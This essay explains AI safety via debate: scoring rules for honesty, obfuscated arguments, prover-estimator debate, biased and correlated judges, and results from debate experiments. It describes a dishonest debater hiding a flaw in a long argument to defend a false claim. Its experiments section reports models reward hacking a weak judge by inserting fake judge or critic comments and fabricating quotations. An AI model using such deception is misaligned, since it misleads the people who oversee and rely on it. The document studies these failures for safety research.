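Suppose a traveller asks Alice whether their passport will arrive within two weeks. Alice knows that 90 of the last 100 did, so she says yes, with 90% confidence. The passport takes five weeks, and the traveller misses their flight. Alice was honest, and she may be perfectly calibrated, but her answer was wrong.

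A debater that sincerely reports 99% confidence in each of 100 claims, and is right about 80 of them, is honest but badly calibrated. A debater can also be calibrated but dishonest. If it knows the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which are "yes", and gives a 50% chance of "yes" each time, it is perfectly calibrated but is hiding the answers.

Whether debaters do best by being honest depends on the scoring rule. In *Debate update*, a 2020 account of their experiments at OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano imagine a claim with an honest probability of 98%, which a dishonest debater puts at 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. They therefore score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and train it to maximise its average score. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator gains about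 0.02 points relative to an honest debater on each of the 98 true ones and loses about 5.3 on each of the two false ones, a net loss of nearly nine points. Debaters then do best by stating what they believe, provided somebody can eventually settle the claim.

Barnes and Christiano want models to "honestly tell us everything they know". If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should say what they are. They worry more about harm from misalignment, where the system knows that people would dislike the result, than about harm from incompetence. Barnes told Filan that debate won't help a robot that walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are. But if people know everything the model knows, they can ask whether it is deceiving them and use its knowledge for their own ends.

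*Scalable oversight* can therefore mean either training that makes honesty the model's best policy or a mechanism that catches a model when it says something false. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes the two. Alice's answer about the passport fails only by the second standard.

Buhl and colleagues usually use "honesty" to mean giving correct answers, but in one passage they distinguish the two. They suggest that a debate protocol might need weaker assumptions if it aims "only for honesty rather than accuracy", and leave the details to future work. They hope to relax the stability assumption, which is the main limit on what the best current protocol can establish.

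### Pinning down what a debater means

Some dishonest arguments work because their words change meaning. One question in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran was about an iceberg floating in a tub, with a large air bubble inside the ice. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side.

"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. An increase for the ice and air together would, but that doesn't happen. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest one attacked by choosing the meaning that made it true. Each argument was limited to 250 characters, which left little room to explain the trick, and the judge couldn't simply punish ambiguity because honest debaters were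 ambiguous too.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can question that copy, which has no idea which part of the argument is now under attack. Bob asks Alice's copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If it says no, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. He can ask several times, and if the answers conflict, he shows the judge the contradiction. (Nobody can copy a human debater, so in the experiments the players could rewind the debate, or a teammate who had left the room could answer instead.)

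In theory, cross-examination lets debate go beyond PSPACE to the class NEXP, where even the proof of a "yes" can be exponentially long. The argument for this relies on the debaters being copies of each other, so each can predict what the other would say.

Cross-examination tests consistency, however, so it is better suited to exposing liars than to finding the truth. A debater who sincerely but wrongly believes that an expedited passport takes two weeks will give every questioner the same answer. Another rule from Barnes and colleagues has the same limitation. They tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and so to accept anything on which both agree. If both have read the same outdated web page, the judge will accept their mistake as fact.

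### A flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination helps Bob when knowing what Alice means is enough for him to tell which step is false, but it doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. Bob knows the conclusion is false, but he has to pick a step to challenge. If he guesses, he finds the flaw in about one debate out of 1,000 and Alice wins the rest, so training would teach her to make more arguments like this.

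Bob's explanation of how he knows the conclusion is false may itself be an argument of 1,000 steps, and Alice can reply that it must contain a flaw somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments and two debaters making the same complaint. The judge can't easily tell which argument is flawed by checking steps, because almost every step in the flawed one is right too. The judge would have to check 500 of its steps to have an even chance of finding the mistake.

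For example, a fast test can show that a huge number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Alice says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factors. To show which claim is false, Bob would have to find a factor, and common encryption systems depend on this being infeasible. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate in practice. Bob might convince the judge that finding a factor is far harder than checking his test, so his failure to find one doesn't show that the number is prime.

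They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims both A and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, her second claim is false if A is true, and her first is false if A is false. Exactly one of the two is wrong, and nobody knows which. She can defend each of them in the same way with new statements, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true.

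A judge would notice if A were irrelevant, so Alice has to pick statements that an honest debater might plausibly make. Barnes and Christiano were able to pick such statements for all the physics questions they studied. Honest arguments were no simpler, and two that they partly wrote out had around 30 claims each before they were half finished. At the ends of the branches, the widest disagreement was over whether a claim was roughly 100% or 96% likely, so the judge often needed to be 99% sure of a small claim to favour the honest side.

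This evidence comes from a small team working on a few questions, and Barnes said in the comments that they hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts. She has since said that the honest players may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Still, the human players had no special training in deception, and a system that had practised over millions of debates would presumably be better at deception than they were.

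The difficulty is partly that a physicist may know from experience that an approach is wrong but be unable to turn that knowledge into steps a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if someone could search all of it for a single flaw, or if it would hold up unless it had many flaws. In complexity terms, they expect debaters limited to polynomial time to establish only what one of them could write out in full for a judge to check. This class of problems is called MA, whereas the 2018 theorem covered PSPACE.

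One solution, used in the doubly-efficient protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is to write everything out. But this gives up the main attraction of debate, which is having to follow only a single path through a huge argument.

### Paying for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate keeps the single path. Alice, the prover, makes subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how probable they are instead of finding the flaw.

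Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and exactly one is flawed. Bob knows this but not which step it is, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If he treated the steps as independent, he would give the conclusion 0.99^100, or about 37%, so he could doubt it without disputing any particular step. But the protocol also lets him give a probability to every combination of true and false steps. If he spreads all the probability evenly over the combinations with exactly one false step, each step still gets 99% but the conclusion gets 0%.

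In the version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* revised in July 2026, the game runs as follows.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states how probable a yes is.
2. Alice receives a small opening payment, which on average is proportional to the probability that Bob gave her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
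4. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims.
5. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
6. Alice picks a subclaim to debate next, and Bob's probability for it carries over. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the subclaim is simple enough for a person.
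7. Alice says once more in which direction Bob is wrong, and a person's judgement settles the payment. Alice has to supply the evidence for this last claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Her payment in each round is

g(z − p) / s^k.

Here p is Bob's earlier probability and z is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. Alice's guess g is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The round number k counts down to 0, so rewards are larger in later rounds. The number s measures stability. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the claim above them is off by at most s times that amount.

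In an argument where all 100 steps have to hold, s is 100. Doubting each step by 1% can lower confidence in the conclusion from 100% to zero, as Bob has just shown. A claim that most of 60 studies support a drug is much more stable. If 40 of them do, ten of those would have to fail before the majority disappeared, so s is 40 divided by 10, or 4. Doubting each favourable study by 1% can lower confidence in the conclusion by at most 4 percentage points.

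Suppose the designers set s to 4 and there is one layer of subclaims. Alice then gets an opening reward of 1/16, or 0.0625, if Bob fully agrees with her. Now suppose Bob instead gives her answer a probability of 0%, and supports this with probabilities under which it always fails.

| Alice's argument | What Bob says about each supporting step | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|
| False: one hidden flaw in 100 steps | 99% | 0 |
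| True: 100 sound steps, all needed | 99% | 0.01 |
| True: 40 of 60 studies support the drug | 75% | 0.25 |

In the first case, Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is sound and loses 0.99 if it is flawed. She picks the flawed step once in 100 tries, so she breaks even on average, and saying "too high" is no better.

In the third case, Bob can deny the majority only by doubting each favourable study by 25%, and Alice wins that 0.25 when a person checks one. If he denies the majority but then admits that the studies are sound, he contradicts himself and loses the same 0.25 a round earlier. He would have lost only 0.0625 by agreeing with her from the start, so he does best to tell the truth.

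The second case is troublesome because Alice is right and knows it, but Bob does better to claim a flaw. He loses only 0.01 by denying that she is right and would lose 0.0625 by agreeing. The designers could set s to 100 to protect arguments like hers, but that would shrink the opening payment to 1/10,000 and make the training signal much weaker.

### What the proof establishes

Two results support the protocol. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable way to split the question, she can earn an average of at least

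1 / s^(d+1)

against any Bob, however powerful, where d is the number of layers. And whatever strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob with computing needs not too far above hers who holds her average to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly.

People could use the second result to check on training. In the example with s = 4 and one layer, the full amount is 0.0625. If Alice earns 0.05 on average against a Bob who plays as well as he can, she must be answering at least about 80% of questions correctly.

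For this to work, Bob only needs probabilities whose errors Alice can't exploit on average, which is a form of calibration. He doesn't have to be right about individual steps, and his 99% is never exactly right, since each step is either true or false. If Bob is calibrated in this way, Alice's best policy is to give correct answers, at least on questions where she knows the answers and can give a stable argument.

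The conditions are hard to meet. Bob needs eight times as much computing power for each extra subclaim in a round, so splitting a claim into ten parts instead of three takes about two million times as much. Long arguments therefore need many layers with few subclaims in each. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct that strategy, because every step requires the true answers, so training has to find the strategy some other way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

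The two debaters also need to know the same things. If Alice knew where the flaw was in the first row of the table and Bob didn't, she would always pick a sound step, say "too low", and collect 0.01 for a false argument. A commenter raised this problem under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post about the first version. Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or very similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. He agreed that the guarantee would fail if Alice were stronger.

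The theory is also new. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers found and fixed before becoming coauthors. In the first attempt to train models this way, described in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used a language model with about a billion parameters for both roles, on questions about long reading passages. They report that training settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing informative. They attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, not just to the model's size. They may be right, but they trained Bob to match the correct labels for subclaims rather than to win the game, so their result is weak evidence about the protocol.

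### Arguments that depend on every step

Barnes admired the proof but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said that the proof didn't solve the examples from 2020. Anyone can stop obfuscated arguments from winning by rejecting every argument that might be one. Accepting the honest arguments that look the same is the hard part, and Irving agreed that the new protocol doesn't do this when those honest arguments are unstable.

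How much this matters depends on how often a true answer has a stable argument. For the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that such an argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the answer. Their proof uses John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which takes a majority vote at each stage. Similarly, if a programmer supplies many tests of a program's required behaviour, a reviewer can doubt any one of them and still trust the program. If all the logic is in one giant function with no tests, the reviewer can reasonably suspect a bug without being able to point to it.

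But somebody has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Three travel blogs that give the same passport time are only one piece of evidence if they all copied the same page. Mathematical proofs are a different problem, because a single bad step invalidates a proof however honest its author is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests checking proofs with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and saving debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would help a great deal with mathematics, but it would do little for the physicist whose long argument is informal and whose confidence comes from experience.

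### What a limited debater can owe

The proof supports the view that a debater with limited computing power can be held only to honesty. It guarantees correct answers only if Alice can already answer every subclaim correctly. In effect, it shows that telling the truth is the best strategy for a debater who knows it and can defend it in a stable way. It gives no reason to expect correct answers from an ignorant debater, and no other set of rules could give one.

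The protocol may even discourage honesty when Alice knows something she can't defend. A user would often like to hear "I'm 95% sure, but my argument wouldn't survive a debate", but under these rules Alice has little to gain by defending such an answer. This is a serious loss if people want to learn everything a model knows. Barnes notes that models may also know things that can't be supported by any argument people could understand, so even a perfect debate would leave part of their knowledge hidden.

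However, Alice's sincerity doesn't help the traveller who misses the flight. Buhl and colleagues' safety argument also depends on how many answers are wrong, regardless of what the system believed.

A stronger reason to reward correctness is that nobody can see what a debater believes. Rewards can depend only on what the debaters say and what the judge can check. If the rules excused honest mistakes, liars would claim to have made them. After giving an obfuscated argument, Alice could say that she believed all 1,000 steps, and nobody could prove otherwise. So the rules have to penalise wrong answers, even from honest debaters.

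Users can reasonably expect a well-trained debater to give an honest answer with a calibrated probability, but not necessarily a correct one. The traveller who hears "90%" can apply a month earlier if missing the flight would be a disaster. A calibrated answer is much more useful than a merely sincere one, since an overconfident debater can also be sincere.

The remaining disagreement is about fragile arguments, and a theorem could settle much of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* leaves open whether stability is necessary. If some protocol made it best for limited debaters to report their beliefs even when their arguments were unstable, while obfuscated arguments still lost, Buhl and colleagues' suggestion would be right and honesty would be the better target. A proof that no such protocol can exist would show that aiming for honesty gains nothing, because the rules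 would still have to reject the same arguments.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case, proposed an experiment that could show how much is at stake. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge doesn't, and they debate whether the book uses a certain theorem to prove a certain result. A dishonest debater can present a different valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural, as a researcher would when giving advice. Pfau admits it is unclear what independent evidence would look like here. If debaters could find stable arguments for nearly all such questions, people could insist on correctness and lose little. If they could find them for only one in five, a protocol that requires stability couldn't give reliable answers to the other four, even when both debaters knew the answers.

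## Questions of value and judges with shared errors

Even debaters who know every fact can't look up the answer to "Should we interview Eve?" An employer can check whether Eve has the qualifications on her résumé. But if another candidate has slightly better grades and had a much easier start in life, people who agree on every fact about the two may still disagree about who deserves the interview. Political questions are often like this too. If debaters are to argue about such questions, someone has to define what a correct winner would be.

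### Moral facts, reflection or no debate at all

One possibility is that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks, and that the winner should be the debater who gives them. A society that unanimously approved of slavery would then be wrong about it, just as a judge can be wrong about whether 15 is prime. Many people find this convincing, but Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, say that objective goodness, if it exists, is "not yet available as a target for AI training". Nobody has a set of moral answers known to be correct, so even those who believe in moral facts have to rely on people's moral judgements as evidence.

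That evidence may be poor. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish the technical problem of making AI systems act on the intended values from the normative problem of choosing those values. They say the normative problem has received relatively little attention, and that technical proposals often just assume human preferences are the right target. An evolutionary debunking argument casts doubt on that assumption. Natural selection favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors leave descendants, and would have done so whether or not those attitudes were true. If so, all human judges may have inherited the same mistakes, which none of them would notice.

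Alternatively, the winner could be the answer the judge would endorse on reflection, which is the considered verdict applied to morality. Irving and Askell imagine a judge without biases or gaps in knowledge, but doubt that the idea is well defined for real people. They cite Robert Sugden's objection that a person isn't a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. Removing the biases may not reveal a single set of values. Someone who reads about Eve's hardships first may reach a different view from someone who reads the other candidate's grades first, even if neither makes a mistake.

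Reflection also needs a method, but philosophers have no agreed way to check a moral argument. Wei Dai is pessimistic about AI systems for reasons of this kind, and refers readers to his essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (metaphilosophy is the study of how philosophy makes progress). According to *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?*, he is concerned that an AI system could hold bad philosophical assumptions, for instance about ethics, and still be competent enough to cause a disaster. People have made progress in philosophy without a procedure that guarantees more of it. The lack of such a procedure is a serious problem for debate, which relies on judges to recognise good philosophical arguments.

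The most cautious option is not to use debate for such questions. Irving and colleagues admitted in 2018 that one could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They called for experiments on moral questions with biased human judges, which they thought researchers could start without waiting for better AI systems. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues excluded questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements" from their safety case, and limited their research agent to questions on which they expected people to have less systematic bias.

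This is sensible for an agent deciding how a program should store data, but the boundary is hard to draw. Irving and Askell point out that people's values are entangled with many facts. Suppose researchers ask the agent which of two flaws in a chatbot to fix first. One causes the chatbot to give a few users dangerous medical advice, and the other causes it to insult thousands. The answer depends partly on how many people each flaw affects, which is a factual question, and partly on how bad an insult is.

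The debaters could settle the numbers and let people weigh them. In politics, they could debate how two immigration policies would affect wages, and voters could decide how much wages matter. This seems the best political use of debate, although a debater could still influence the decision by choosing which facts to raise.

### Judges who already believe the conclusion

A debate about values is pointless if the judges can't change their minds. Irving and colleagues asked whether arguments could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. Their main reason for doubt was belief bias, which affects factual questions too. Compare these two arguments:

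- All tropical islands are warm. Bali is warm. So Bali is a tropical island.
- All volcanic islands are warm. Iceland is a volcanic island. So Iceland is warm.

Only the argument about Iceland is valid, meaning its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were. A judge with belief bias prefers the argument about Bali because its conclusion is familiar and true.

Debate is vulnerable to this bias because it follows a single path. Suppose Alice says Eve must be unreliable because her résumé has a two-year gap, and the judge has always believed this about gaps. Bob replies that Eve was caring for her father, and that such gaps don't predict how well people work. Alice knows he is right, so she drops the point and attacks something else. The judge still doesn't believe Bob, but neither debater discusses the gap further because they agree about it.

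Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to judges who are less prone to belief bias, which psychologists can partly predict from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Instructions may also help, since people can score higher on science tests when the wording directs them to what they know instead of what they believe. The evidence on whether time pressure matters is mixed, and one study found, surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduced the bias. Well-trained debaters would also learn to influence the bias. Irving and colleagues expect this to help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and to do harm otherwise.

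Irving and Askell propose an experiment that could show which it is. It builds on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving the applicants White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to the employer's decision. If one debater, Alice, makes a case against an applicant, Eve, that depends on Eve's name, the other debater, Bob, can say so, and at least some judges may be ashamed to agree with Alice.

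Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore show judges the same résumé under different names and count how often the decision changes, with and without a debate. But the judges, unlike the employers, would know they were in an experiment, and a judge who rejected everyone would pass. Still, the test can detect one kind of moral error without anyone deciding who deserved an interview.

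Good results from human judges need careful reading. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when they check the work of more capable models. They reanalysed earlier research in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

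### Persuasion without an opponent

AI systems can change people's minds about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than these debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

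So people's existing beliefs are less of an obstacle than one might fear. But accuracy had little to do with the change. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A system could presumably use such conversations to instil prejudice as well as reduce it.

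These findings only partly carry over to debate, because just one side argued in each conversation. In a debate, Bob is rewarded for exposing Alice's false claims, and people who miss a false claim on their own may well recognise it once he points it out. But the study shows how much the judge depends on Bob, since a judge is unlikely to notice false claims he doesn't challenge.

The AI systems' advantage over people matters less for debate, where both sides are AI systems of matched strength. The advantage also seems to have come mostly from how much the systems wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than elite debaters who had received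 extra coaching.

Debate already limits how much each side can say, which should remove most of this advantage. Some may remain, because a false claim can take one sentence to make and three to refute. Alice might make 12 claims when Bob has room to answer only four. Under the 2018 rules, Bob needs to expose only one flaw to win. That works if the judge can ignore the other 11 claims, but the people in this study weren't asked to do so.

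Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who votes immediately after a debate may therefore be recording a change of mind that won't last, which is a problem if the aim is the view people would hold on reflection. The later view isn't necessarily wiser, since people may have forgotten the arguments. But designers who want considered verdicts could at least ask some of their judges again after a few months.

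### How voting can make judges worse

When judges' errors are independent, a majority vote improves judgement that is slightly better than chance and worsens judgement that is slightly worse. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time. Irving and Askell mention this effect, which follows from Condorcet's jury theorem.

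A shared bias can make voting harmful even when each judge is right more than half the time. Suppose half the claims are true, but the judges are too trusting. Each accepts 90% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, so each is again right 60% of the time.

| Who decides | True claims judged correctly | False claims judged correctly | All claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% | 60% |
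| A majority of nine | 99.9% | 10% | 55% |
| Nine, with eight votes needed to accept | 77% | 80% | 79% |

A majority of nine does worse than a single judge, because voting amplifies the tendency to say yes. The last row is more encouraging, since it shows that designers can correct a bias they know about. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal for testing debate, would model judges with signal detection theory, which measures how well a judge distinguishes true claims from false ones separately from how readily the judge says yes. But these measurements require claims that researchers already know to be true or false, and for moral questions they would have few beyond special cases like the résumés.

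Training makes shared errors even more harmful. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of debates, but a shared error rewards the same false answer every time. The debaters will learn to give that answer, and the model trained to imitate the judges will learn to accept it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in research done by AI agents, where optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

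Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't necessarily help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* notes that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones, because the systems share weights, data and training methods. A panel of nine copies of one model may therefore be little more reliable than a single copy. The forum version adds that debate lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence, so it may not work for automated alignment research.

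### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* offers a remedy for cases where people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may replace the judges' answers with his own on any set of questions up to that fraction. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human judgements. Irving says that with unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument this robust.

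Suppose judges could face 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule them on 100 questions. Alice claims that the answer to most of a particular 1,001 of these questions is yes. If the judges would say yes to 700, Bob would have to change 200 answers to remove the majority, which is more than he is allowed, so Alice wins. If they would say yes to only 560, he needs to change 60, and she loses. Whether the judges' errors are random or shared doesn't matter, because Bob can overrule them on whichever questions hurt Alice's claim most.

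Bob can't write down his whole set if there are too many questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, the system asks Cliff whether he rejects the judges' answer, then resets him so that his choices can't depend on what he has already heard. To check that he doesn't reject too many answers, the system also asks him about random questions. If ε is 1% and Cliff rejects the answers to 30 out of 1,000 random questions, he has almost certainly broken the rule. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to let him do it gradually.

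It is harder to decide which questions to count. If the judges could face a million questions instead of 10,000, 1% would be 10,000, and Bob could overrule them on all 1,001 that matter to Alice. A commenter raised this objection with an example about computer programs. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could rewrite all of them if he can choose them after hearing the question. Eve is in the same position, because very few of the questions people answer concern her.

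Designers could count only the questions that come up in debates. Irving points out that they can find these by watching the trained debaters, but they still have to assume how often people get them wrong. Debaters might steer towards strange questions because people answer them badly. Someone who gets 1% of everyday questions wrong could get nearly all of the strange ones wrong.

Choosing ε is also difficult. One reply under the post suggests raising it until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it a little. This may work for AI research, where people can see whether progress has stopped, but it is hard to see an equivalent for a system that gives advice on inheritance tax. And if most judges share a prejudice against people like Eve, the prejudice may affect most of the answers that matter to her, in which case no small ε would cover it.

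### Whose judgement counts

Calling a judgement an error assumes a standard that it fails to meet. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about some actions even at reflective equilibrium. They also point out that the right answer can depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another. They mostly discuss the values of a single person, because that problem is already hard.

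Using a larger panel of judges has a drawback when people disagree about values. Suppose 60% of potential judges think employers should favour candidates who have overcome hardship, and 40% think only qualifications should count. A random panel of nine will side with the majority about 73% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 will do so practically always. This would be a good reason to use a large panel for a question of fact, but here it means that the 40% have almost no influence on the answers everyone receives.

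With more than two options, there may be no stable majority. Suppose three judges are choosing between Alaska, Bali and Hawaii, and one cares only about surfing, one only about price and one only about travel time. Each has a consistent ranking, but their majority votes form the same cycle as the preferences of the single judge who cared about all three.

Choosing better judges can introduce bias. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur superforecasters who predict world events better than many professionals. Researchers can test candidates against known answers on factual questions, but on moral questions, whoever selects the judges largely determines the answers. One filter that Irving and Askell consider compares each judge's verdicts with those of other judges. Dropping people who often disagree with the rest may remove careless judges, but it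 will also remove people with minority views. Irving and Askell warn that any filter needs careful scrutiny for this kind of bias, and UK AISI lists how to weight responses as an open problem.

Debaters could also report the disagreement instead of resolving it. "Six people in ten would interview Eve" is a factual claim that raters can check. A good debater could also explain which considerations divide people. This would be honest and useful, but the employer would still have to decide.

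Irving and Askell count an AI system as aligned if it recognises such disagreements and either chooses an action that is reasonable on every side or hands the question back to people. The employer, for example, might be able to interview both candidates. If no such action is available, they regard inaction as a usually safe fallback, though not for a driver whose brakes have failed. Inaction is safest when a decision could be catastrophic and people can wait. In ordinary decisions it often favours one side, as when the employer is still deliberating at the deadline and Eve doesn't get an interview.

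## What debate experiments measure

The main debate experiments use questions with known answers, because a debate with no agreed answer, such as whether Eve deserves an interview, can't be scored. They count how often the correct answer wins. This tests truth directly, but it tests usefulness, considered judgement and safety indirectly at best.

### Four or six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment in 2018, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of the pen stroke. They trained it on randomly chosen pixels and then did not train it further.

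In the debate, two programs saw the whole image. One had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Irving and colleagues call them the honest player and the liar, so "honest" here means correct. The players took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They had no training in debate and chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, which approximates perfect play.

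| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar free to change digit | Honest player wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the gain depends on making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. Without this rule, the liar wins whenever the judge rates any wrong digit highest. Suppose the image shows a 5. If the honest player reveals a pixel that makes an 8 unlikely, an uncommitted liar can steer the judge towards a 6 instead, but a liar who has committed to 8 must keep arguing for it.

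When the liar had to commit to a digit, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. If the players revealed the same pixels in every game, commitment would not help the honest player, because the right digit beats each of the other nine exactly when the judge rates it highest of all ten. The improvement must therefore come from which pixels the players reveal. An honest player who knows that the lie is "8" can look for the pixels that best rule out an 8.

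Commitment also makes the order of play matter less. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when moving second and 67.4% when moving first. With commitment, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%. This fits Kovařík and Carey's suggestion that if the outcome depends heavily on who speaks first, it is a sign that the debate is far from promoting truth.

The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the players could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. An honest player could have disproved a false claim of 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow it.

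The experiment shows that the correct label can usually win a debate even when the judge is wrong more often than right from four random pixels alone. It doesn't measure usefulness, considered judgement or safety, because an image of a 5 has one correct label, and no label is more helpful or more dangerous than another.

### Training a model to win

The mathematics debates that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2026 came much closer to the original proposal, because the debaters were language models learning to win. Alice solved a problem and Bob criticised her solution. A weaker, fixed model then cast eight votes on her final answer. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share.

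Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training Alice. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when she faced the judge without Bob, 74.7% with Bob, and 77.3% when the answer key replaced the judge. Adding Bob therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training with the answer key.

Two percentage points is a small gain, but Bob also kept Alice's accuracy near its peak as training continued. This matters more because people without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, she was inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic in about 90% of cases. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

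The experiment measures how often Alice is right and how well the judge's verdicts match the key, and a debate can score well on one and badly on the other. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, Bob fabricated quotations from Alice's solution and the judge was easily swayed, but Alice's answers were still more accurate than they were without Bob. Kenton and colleagues report a similar result from Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Users may be able to tolerate a Bob who bluffs if they only ever receive Alice's opening answer, but not if they also read the transcript.

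The success also depended on limiting Bob to at most 150 words. Without this limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something limits them. However, the word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

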